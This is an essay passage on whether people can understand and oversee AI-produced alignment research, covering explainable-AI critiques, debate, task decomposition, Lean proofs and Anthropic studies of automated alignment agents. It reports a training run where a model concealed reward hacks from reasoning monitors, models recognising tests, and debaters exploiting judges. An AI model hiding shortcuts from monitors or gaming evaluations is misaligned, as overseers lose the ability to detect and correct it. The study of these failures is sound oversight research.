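A more damaging charge against explainable AI is that its explanations are made up after the fact. A person who has acted on impulse can usually produce a respectable reason for it, and LIME's weighted sum may be no closer to the network's real reasons. The critics Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold" and say that they give people "ersatz understanding". Fleisher sets out what he considers the best version of the objection:

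1. The explanation is a model that computes something different from the network it is supposed to explain.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, meaning that it sometimes gives a different output from the network.
3. An explanation with both these features probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So explanations of this kind don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

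Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple model matched the network perfectly, people could use the simple model and throw the network away. He rejects the third because scientists understand a great deal through models with the same two features. For example, vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, which is puzzling if natural selection favours the selfish. Biologists explain it with a repeated game in which players who return favours do better in the long run. The model falsely assumes that bats deal with one another only in pairs, reproduce asexually and are infinite in number, but it still shows how sharing could spread.

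Fleisher distinguishes such idealisations from plain mistakes by looking for three benefits. An idealisation makes a model simple enough to follow. It can also signal that a factor doesn't matter by giving it a value so obviously false that no competent user would take it literally, as the ideal gas law does when it sets the forces between molecules to zero. And it helps people concentrate on one causal pattern among many. LIME provides all three benefits when it greys out most of a picture. Fleisher treats them as evidence that can be overturned, because a model may be simple and wrong, so he also wants the model to predict well.

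He is right that an explanation doesn't have to be perfect to give understanding. But biologists know that bats reproduce sexually, and physicists know roughly at what pressures the gas law fails. A LIME user often lacks this kind of knowledge. LIME approximates the network only for inputs close to the one it is explaining, so an overseer may learn nothing about the rare prompt that produces a lie from accurate explanations of a thousand honest answers. This is a serious limitation if rare behaviour is her main worry. As with the useful falsehoods that Elgin defends, she needs to know roughly where the simplification stops working.

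In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez would rather give up the word "explanation". He argues that a scientific explanation must be true, and that nobody can give a true explanation of a deep network's output. Even someone who could see all the numbers in the network could not say what each contributed. As Duede also noted, many different networks can do equally well on the same tests, so Páez thinks nobody can verify which one produced the output.

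This last point doesn't hold for a company examining its own model, because its engineers know exactly which network they ran. Researchers can read and change every value in a network, which no biologist can do with a cell, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts this as a distinctive advantage of the field. The difficulty, according to Páez's other argument, is in making sense of the values.

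His positive proposal, to judge methods by whether they give people understanding, survives this criticism. He would allow methods to use simple models that are "true enough" for the purpose. He regards understanding as a kind of success, which people can show by answering what-if questions like Grimm's, repairing a system, or even exploiting it. Experiments can test whether a method helps people do these things.

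### What people learn from being shown an explanation

The experiments that Páez cites are discouraging. In 2020 Alqaraawi and colleagues showed people saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's decision, and asked them how the network would classify new pictures. The maps helped very little. In 2021 van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system. Some participants saw the rule behind the advice, some saw what change in the situation would have changed the advice, and others saw no explanation. The researchers then measured whether participants could name the factor that decided the advice, and whether they could predict the advice in a new situation.

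| What people saw | Naming the deciding factor | Predicting new advice |
|---|---|---|
| The rule behind the advice | Better than with no explanation | No better |
| What would have changed the advice | No better | No better |

People who saw the rule could say why the system had given a piece of advice, but they still couldn't predict what it would do next. In terms of the abilities Hills lists, they could follow an explanation and perhaps repeat it, but couldn't draw the parallel conclusion in a similar case.

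An earlier experiment, by Lim and colleagues in 2009, was somewhat more favourable to rules, which produced more understanding and more trust than explanations of what would have changed the output. The extra trust is useful only when the system is right. Developers of these methods have also been slow to test them on people. Keane and colleagues surveyed 117 papers that evaluated explanations of what would have changed the output, and only 36 (31%) included a user study.

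These experiments tested how well people could predict a system's output, not how well they could find a mistake in a research report. The results are still relevant to finding mistakes, because someone who has no idea what a system will do next won't be surprised by a faulty output. It is less clear how far the results apply to current agents, because Ana can ask an agent questions, which she can't do with a saliency map. An agent might also notice which of her beliefs is keeping her from understanding, as Malfatti thinks a good explainer must. But an agent that can adapt an explanation to Ana can also make a wrong explanation more convincing to her.

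This can happen to experts too. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites several cases in which interpretability researchers had a plausible explanation of a network that turned out to be incomplete, or not to correspond to anything inside the network. In another case, two groups studied how the same model carries out an algorithmic task. Each produced a seemingly valid explanation, but the mechanisms they described were inconsistent with each other. An overseer who read only one of the explanations would probably have felt that she understood the network.

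### Explanations that could turn out wrong

Boge and Mosig propose requiring explanations drawn from AI tools to make predictions that could fail. They illustrate the value of a tested explanation with scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave its sailors a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards, the cure sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made it much less effective, as had replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. People could explain these failures only after chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which also made it possible to produce the vitamin cheaply.

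"Citrus juice cures scurvy" and "something in fresh lemons cures scurvy" explain Lind's results equally well. They come apart over boiled juice. Boge and Mosig want a good explanation to do the same: to lead people to expect some new piece of evidence that its rivals would lead them not to expect. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E, which the philosophers Schupbach and Sprenger defend. Leaving background knowledge out of the notation, it is:

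power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

It runs from −1, where H would perfectly explain the absence of E, through 0, where H is irrelevant to E, to 1, where H explains E perfectly.

Let H be the hypothesis that the agents' method made the model honest, and let the only rival be that the model has learned to recognise tests. Suppose Carla considers the two equally likely. On either hypothesis, she would give a probability of, say, 95% to seeing almost no lying in the agents' original tests. Her probability for H therefore stays at 50% whether she sees almost no lying or a lot of it, and the power of H is zero. This is why Ben gains so little by rerunning those tests.

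Now suppose Carla designs situations that the model can't easily tell from ordinary use. She still puts the probability of seeing almost no lying at 95% if the model is honest, but at only 10% if it merely recognises tests. If she then sees almost no lying, her confidence in H rises to about 90% (0.475/0.525). If she sees a lot, it falls to about 5% (0.025/0.475). The power of H is now about 0.89. These numbers are invented, and the 10% is the most worrying because the model may be better at recognising tests than Carla thinks. In that case, the rival hypothesis also predicts almost no lying here, and her new test is as uninformative as the old ones.

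Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that an explanation be testable. To count as an explanation in mechanistic interpretability, it must also be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, and give a step-by-step causal account. They rank the explanations that qualify by further virtues, of which they consider three the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success with data that nobody had when the explanation was devised), and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would make it less accurate or more complicated. If the agents responded to every awkward transcript by adding an exception to their account of why the model is honest, the account would be easy to vary, and Carla should think less of it even if it fitted all the data.

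They judge the main methods in the field as follows.

| Method | What researchers get from it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Groups of similar inputs or internal states | Testable, and as simple as one likes | Doesn't identify causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | A list of features, only a few active at once, that together approximate the network's internal state | Testable on new data | Easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features, some of which hardly affect the output |
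| Circuits | A part of the network that carries out a particular task | Causal, and testable by changing the part | Few general laws, and little on how circuits relate to one another |
| Compact proofs | A mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy, based on an explanation from another method | Rewards accuracy and simplicity together | Not yet informative for much larger networks |

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a network works to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every possible input would also prove such a figure, but it would take an extremely long time and explain nothing. Researchers who know the mechanism can take shortcuts in the proof, so a better explanation gives a shorter proof and a guaranteed figure closer to the true one. This makes it a good test of an explanation, because one that merely sounds right won't shorten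 the proof. The method would be especially valuable to Ana, who could rely on a checked proof without judging the explanation behind it. But the models whose release she has to decide on are far larger than those on which the method works.

### When the AI explains itself

Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers an explanation in plain language. An accident at Google shows how such an explanation can stop being informative. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so anyone who monitored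 only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

It was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the drop very probably came from the penalty and not from training in general. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

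That policy removes one source of pressure, but it doesn't make the reasoning complete. Even at the start of the run, the reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine. Some models can also change what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring this ability did not yet exist.

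Training puts more pressure on reports for overseers than on private reasoning, because reports are written to satisfy a reader. If developers train agents to write reports that reviewers approve of, the agents will learn to write such reports whether or not they give the real reasons for a result. The same applies to automated researchers' write-ups of their own methods. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In Google's run, the model need not have decided to hide its shortcuts, since training made reasoning that mentioned them less common.

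An explanation tracks the real reasons when it depends on them, so that different reasons would have produced a different explanation. The penalty weakened this dependence, because the model became more likely to write the same innocent-looking reasoning whether or not it had taken a shortcut. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a related distinction. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. For example, two pupils may get every multiplication right, one by adding repeatedly and the other from a memorised table. "She adds repeatedly" would predict both pupils' answers but would be true of only one. The difference would show when they met a number that isn't in the table.

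Researchers can find out which kind of faithfulness they have by intervening on the model. If the agents say that the retrained model is honest because of an internal feature that represents the facts, then weakening that feature should make its answers to users less accurate, and changing the feature should change those answers in the way the explanation predicts. Ben could have someone run this experiment, and he could read the result without being able to follow the whole argument. The result would be much better evidence than the agents' account of what they did. But he would be relying on the agents to have named the right feature and not to have missed another one that takes over when the model detects that it isn't being tested.

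All of this assumes that networks have reasons people could follow if somebody found them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that humans can understand the procedures networks learn when those procedures work on new data. They present it as a conjecture and think that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. It may well be true of induction heads but false of whatever a much more capable model does when it decides how to answer a question about itself. If so, any explanation of that model that Ana could follow would leave out some of the real reasons, and she would need somebody else to tell her whether the missing ones mattered.

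## The view that results can be checked without being reconstructed

If Ana could check the agents' conclusion directly, she would not need the missing reasons or any explanation. People often check arithmetic this way. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who tried the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on in turn would find the smaller one on the 23rd attempt, and a cleverer person might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). But anyone who is told that the factors are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, even if whoever supplied them was guessing.

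Some safety researchers think that enough alignment research works like this for people to oversee it. Judging a result is often easier than producing it, so Ben could reasonably act on work that he could neither have done nor reconstructed. AI models show the same difference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models which solved 60–74% of a set of coding and logic problems could tell 76–91% of the time whether a proposed solution was correct. (The real difference is smaller than it looks, because a guesser will be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on the problem itself.)

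Checking can also be hard. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97, but 8,053 is prime, so a doubter has no factors to check and would have to try all 24 primes up to 89 or learn some number theory. Claims about a model's honesty differ in the same way, because one transcript can prove that a model has lied but cannot prove that it never lies. Mathematicians have worked out short certificates that a number is prime, but nobody knows what a certificate that a model never lies would contain.

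### Carlsmith's plan

In April 2025 Carlsmith argued in detail for handing alignment research to AI, based on what people can check. He adopts the alignment researcher Jan Leike's goal of a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. This goal is fairly modest, because overseers would only have to recognise work as good as the best people already produce, not judge the ideas of a superintelligence. Carlsmith also argues that such an AI is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence without help, they could build this AI too.

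Carlsmith argues that most judgements of an output also rest on a judgement of the process behind it, so people who can recognise good research by their colleagues may not recognise it as well when an AI has written it. A reader of a string theory textbook, for instance, may work through its claims but also consider the authors' reputations and the peer review. A detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob probably couldn't have invented one like it. If Bob were far cleverer, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do good work, but they often lack this reason with an AI.

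Several thousand consistent transcripts from a human team would be strong evidence, since forging them would take months. An AI agent could forge them quickly, so Ben should want the transcripts to come from a log that the agents can't edit.

Carlsmith orders research by how people can check it. His ordering, with examples that are mostly his, looks like this:

| How people can check the work | Elsewhere | In alignment research |
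|---|---|---|
| By a score | Predicting internet text | Lowering a model's measured rate of reward hacking |
| By experiment | Biology and physics | Finding out whether penalising bad intentions in a model's reasoning removes them or hides them |
| By formal proof | Mathematics and logic | Proving a guarantee about a small network's accuracy |
| Only by argument | Philosophy, forecasting and political debate | Working out how a model could become dangerous, or what a body of evidence adds up to |

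He is optimistic about everything except the last row, which he calls conceptual research. There, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and they have to act before they can see the answer. Research counts as conceptual because of how people must check it, regardless of its depth. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

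Carlsmith would first automate the research that people can check, including research in which agents score training methods on benchmarks, and then use it to make the rest safer to automate. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on the methods people use to evaluate AI work. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find mistakes they had missed. They could also study how a model trained on easy problems behaves on harder ones that people can still grade, as evidence of how it would behave on problems nobody can grade.

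He concedes that people's record of judging conceptual work looks weak, since disagreements in philosophy and politics last for generations. Alignment researchers disagree about which work in their own field is good, so it is unclear whose standard "top expert" refers to. Mistakes may also do more harm than in other fields. If a bug spoils a training run, engineers can run it again, but if people accept a flawed argument that a dangerous model is safe, they may not get a second attempt. He also accepts that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The judgement that overseers most need to get right therefore falls in the category of work he trusts people least to check.

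His plan could still improve that judgement, because a method that has helped people find hidden mistakes in a thousand arguments is better than an untried one. But such a test has the same limits as planting faults in models. Someone must decide whether success with string theory or doctored philosophy is good evidence that the method will work on safety assessments, and they can decide this only by argument. The plan therefore still needs an overseer who can follow difficult arguments, though it may leave her with fewer and better-defined ones.

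### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people could judge such arguments with the help of a second AI. In a debate, two equally capable systems defend opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Suppose one agent claims that the honesty tests were similar enough to ordinary use, and a critic replies that nearly all the test prompts contain a phrase that users hardly ever write. The defender has to admit this, deny it or explain why it doesn't matter. If the defender denies it, Ben can search the prompts for the phrase, even though he would probably never have thought to look for it himself. The proposal depends on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

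Ben still has to understand the question and see that the phrase bears on it. He also has to settle the point the debaters have reached, or at least know when he can't. He gets no help with a flaw that neither debater notices, which is a real danger if both are copies of one model.

Elasky and colleagues tested a version of debate in which a model proposes an answer, an equally strong critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges. They compared this with a "consultancy", in which only the proposer argues. With three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers. With the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

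The critics that made no difference were no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when they had a critic. In one of these pairings, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had verified the answer itself in 67–82% of them without a critic and in 16–31% with one. The judges summarised the critic's speech as testimony when they should have checked its claims, which is roughly how Ana treats the agents. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the verdicts, so one independent critique may give overseers most of the benefit. All the tasks were puzzles with known answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to fuzzier work.

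*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results with human judges. The researchers asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a short exchange with or between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

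| What people took part in | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A consultancy with one AI expert | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, while listening to a single expert didn't help at all. But people started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false background belief. The experiment therefore mainly shows that debate can correct a misconception. An overseer who was still wrong four times in ten after a debate could not be the last check on a dangerous model, though these were laypeople reading about 600 words, and Carla might do far better with a week to spare. When AI models judged without an implanted belief, only one of five commercial models improved significantly.

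The debaters in both studies argued as instructed but had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and another in which it reduced reward hacking. An overseer would need to know which of these effects was larger for the debaters she oversees.

### Breaking the question into parts

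Task decomposition is meant to let the judge avoid considering the whole question at once. In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, people or AI systems divide a hard question into easier ones, people check the answers to those, and their judgements inform the answer to the main question. "Did the method make the model honest?" might become "Did the scoring program count lies correctly?", "Did the two copies differ only in how they were trained?" and "Could the model tell that it was being tested?" Ben can answer the first two. The third needs dividing again, and it isn't obvious that repeated division would leave only questions he can answer.

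Someone must also check that the small questions together cover the large one. If the list leaves out whether the model can recognise a test, the conclusion may be wrong even if every answer is right. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory this way, even with AI systems debating each point for them. Bowkis and colleagues expect that the smaller questions will still require judgement, and add that existing methods can't combine uncertain answers that depend on one another.

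When a task can't be divided, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes dividing the supervision by field and asking each expert only to rule out answers. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. This requires much less of each expert, but someone must still understand how the fields bear on one another before anyone approves a report.

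### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematicians have gone furthest in separating checking a result from understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that none of these arrangements could appear in one.

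Nobody could go through the computer's work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this made the theorem unlike earlier ones. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but they believed this one partly because they trusted a computer, which is more like believing an experimental result. Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. In his view, mathematicians had gained a new way of checking proofs, but their concept of proof had not changed.

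Teller seems right about what a proof is, but his reply doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about belief, since people did have to trust the program. Later work reduced how much they had to trust. In 2005, 29 years after the original proof, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof that a general-purpose proof checker could verify. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* gives this delay as typical of how far such checking used to lag behind research.

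Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof reduces an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. Many mathematicians now write such proofs in a language called Lean, which has a small core program, the kernel, that checks that every step follows from the ones before. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, or on whether a person, a search program or an AI model found it, just as checking the factors of 8,051 doesn't depend on how someone found them. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument had problems at first and grew to more than 500 pages, but by November 2026 a machine had verified it.

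On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscripts address 372 open problems, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. They consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. None of the three withdrawn papers did, which is encouraging, but with only three cases it could easily be luck (0.55³ is about 17%).

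### What a proof checker certifies

The kernel certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It can't certify that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right, but in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so nobody could prove it, and people would discover the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers satisfy, the kernel would accept a proof at once.

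The amount of work left for people varies widely. One paper in OpenAI's release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's standard library, so a competent reader can check the statement in minutes. Much more reading is needed for the company Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. To be sure of what Axiom proved, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by AI. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have read them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem turned out to be provable.

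Readers also have to check that the code proves what the paper announces. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For instance, one paper proves a conjecture by Christer Lech that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Somebody also has to run the checker. When Anthropic's agents produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. An AI-written proof may also rely on an extra axiom that it shouldn't use, and Lean itself has had a bug that made some false proofs possible. Specialists know how to deal with all of these problems without following the proof.

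### Knowing that a theorem is true without seeing why

People who rely on a computer to check a proof don't have to follow it themselves, so they may finish with no idea why the theorem holds. The day after OpenAI released its proofs, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of them, if any. He quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The release included a proof of the conjecture, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help and called its central construction "alien craziness". She asked an OpenAI model what one component was supposed to do, and it gathered the answer from all over the paper.

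Moshkovitz had always believed the conjecture, and she is as well prepared as anyone to understand its proof. But she was in something like the position of Burnyeat's schoolboy, who accepts a proof without seeing how it works. Reading the Lean code wouldn't necessarily help her, because the idea that makes the argument work may occupy a few unmarked lines among thousands of routine ones.

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding", and Henry Wilton expected that checking and digesting the proofs in his own area would take months. Aaronson gives a practical reason to seek that understanding. He expects that mathematicians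 who understood the new ideas could do many other things with them, some of them useful, though he notes that people could also leave that to AI.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, go further and say that "Knowledge isn't worth having until it contributes to our understanding". They have in mind cases like the AI-generated proof of a sphere-packing theorem that a company produced in February 2026. The team already formalising the theorem found the code so hard to clean up that they threw it away and wrote their own with AI's help. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, so certifying it added very little. They allow that certification mattered more for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because it left little doubt that the result is correct even though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible".

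Their principle is too strong outside mathematics. People would want to know that a bridge will stand even if nobody could explain why, and Heidari and Mohseni would record such a result as verified but not yet understood. If a machine could certify that the retrained model was safe, Ana could release it even if she understood only what the certificate meant.

### Why nobody can prove that a system is safe

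*Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends formal proof as a way to oversee AI systems whose arguments have become too hard for experts to review. People would still check that the formal statement says what they meant. They can do this for Fermat's Last Theorem because everyone agrees on what the theorem is, so someone who reads Lean can see that the attempt above is wrong because it allows 0. But there is no agreed formal statement of "this system is safe."

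Suppose Carla tries to write down just one part of it, that the retrained model doesn't deceive its users. The model causes no difficulty, since it is a definite mathematical function that gives a probability to each possible reply. She might write:

for every conversation x in S, P(the model's reply to x is in D(x)) < 0.0001

Here S is the set of conversations the model will have, and D(x) is the set of replies that would be deceptive in conversation x. Nobody can specify S, because it depends on what people will ask and on what other software the developer will connect to the model. D(x) is even harder to specify, because a false sentence may be a lie, an honest mistake or a line in a story that the user asked for, and a reply can mislead while containing only true sentences.

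Carla could replace D(x) with something definite, such as replies that contradict a fixed list of facts. But a model could pass by keeping quiet, as it could on a test that counts false statements. The proof would then be valid but certify something Carla didn't mean. She would also have to find a proof, and compact proofs don't yet work well on large networks. A more capable AI might one day overcome that difficulty, but it couldn't settle what counts as deception for people who disagree about it. If it proposed a definition, they would have to understand the definition well enough to decide whether to accept it.

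Formal proof can still take over parts of Ben's job. *Asking the Right Question* points out that Lean is a full programming language, so engineers can use it to prove things about software as well as numbers. They could prove that the agents' scoring program follows its written rules, or that the statistics follow from the recorded scores. Ben could then rely on those parts of the report without rerunning anything. He would still have to decide whether the tests were varied enough and similar enough to ordinary use, using only experiments that might miss something and arguments he may not be able to judge.

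## What happened when AI agents did alignment research

Ben would have an easier job if people had settled in advance which tests count and how to score them. Researchers can set up some alignment problems this way, and in two Anthropic studies from 2026, AI agents worked on such problems and scored higher than human researchers did. The later study also included steps to keep the agents' work readable, so it gives some idea of what an overseer could learn from that work.

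### Ten failures and one score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked whether agents could retrain small AI models to stop misbehaving in ten familiar ways.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
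| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
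| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The percentages come from three to five benchmarks for each failure, on which a perfect model would score 1. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the retraining had covered:

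closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, multiplying the n results together and taking the nth root. Suppose a model starts at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three honesty benchmarks and ends at 0.7, 0.75 and 0.68. It has closed 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 of the gaps to a perfect score, so its overall score is the cube root of 0.05, or about 0.37. If it had made no progress on the third benchmark, its overall score would be zero however well it did on the others, so an agent can't score well by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

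For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and posted the result to a shared forum. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve on but never saw the test questions.

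### Whether the improvements were real

An agent that tries 150 methods may find one that works only on the benchmarks it can see. For each failure, Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark in files that the agents had no permission to read. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

A further test used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model for several turns, and an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The retrained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, although the method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method for reducing deception from the middle of the rankings did about as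 well in the audit, at 5.4. An overseer would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 82% figure that the model had mostly stopped deceiving people.

She could also be misled about side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But their tests were small, so the check could reliably detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Every winning method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

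One run resembled the plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best dataset of only about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap in audits covering ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues warn that the finding doesn't apply to alignment overall.

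### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The researchers never saw how their ideas scored, so they couldn't improve them, while the agents could try again about 150 times. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and point out that the best of about 150 noisy scores will tend to be too high. For example, if 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would be about 13 points too high on average. The audits don't have this problem, because nobody used them to choose the winner.

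Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. These figures probably come from a chart in the study that compares the average of the agents' best ideas with the average of all the human ideas, which favours the agents. The best human idea for deception did much better than 20%, and it used the same mechanism as the agents' winning idea. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

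Chen and colleagues also gave 30 teams of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving each of a team's five agents a different human idea didn't help either, because within about 20 methods the team's methods were no more varied than those of other teams. Human ideas may still have mattered, since all the teams had read the same survey of published research, and on sycophancy 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper by human researchers.

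### What a reader could learn from the write-ups

The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than anyone could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper before training a model. The paper gave the motivation for the method, at least five related works, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system then locked the text so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the score. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the work.

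These are good measures. The locked text solves a problem that also affects human science, and the comparison with the code gives readers some reason to believe that the paper describes what the agent did. But they have to trust the monitor for this, and it ran on the same model as the agents.

The winning method for deception shows how much such a paper can explain. The small model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when someone told it that a document gave the capital as Sydney and asked it to continue, it continued as if that were true. Training it just to resist added text could have made it ignore legitimate instructions too. The agent instead wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It trained the model to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so the statement's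 truth was the only cue for which to do.

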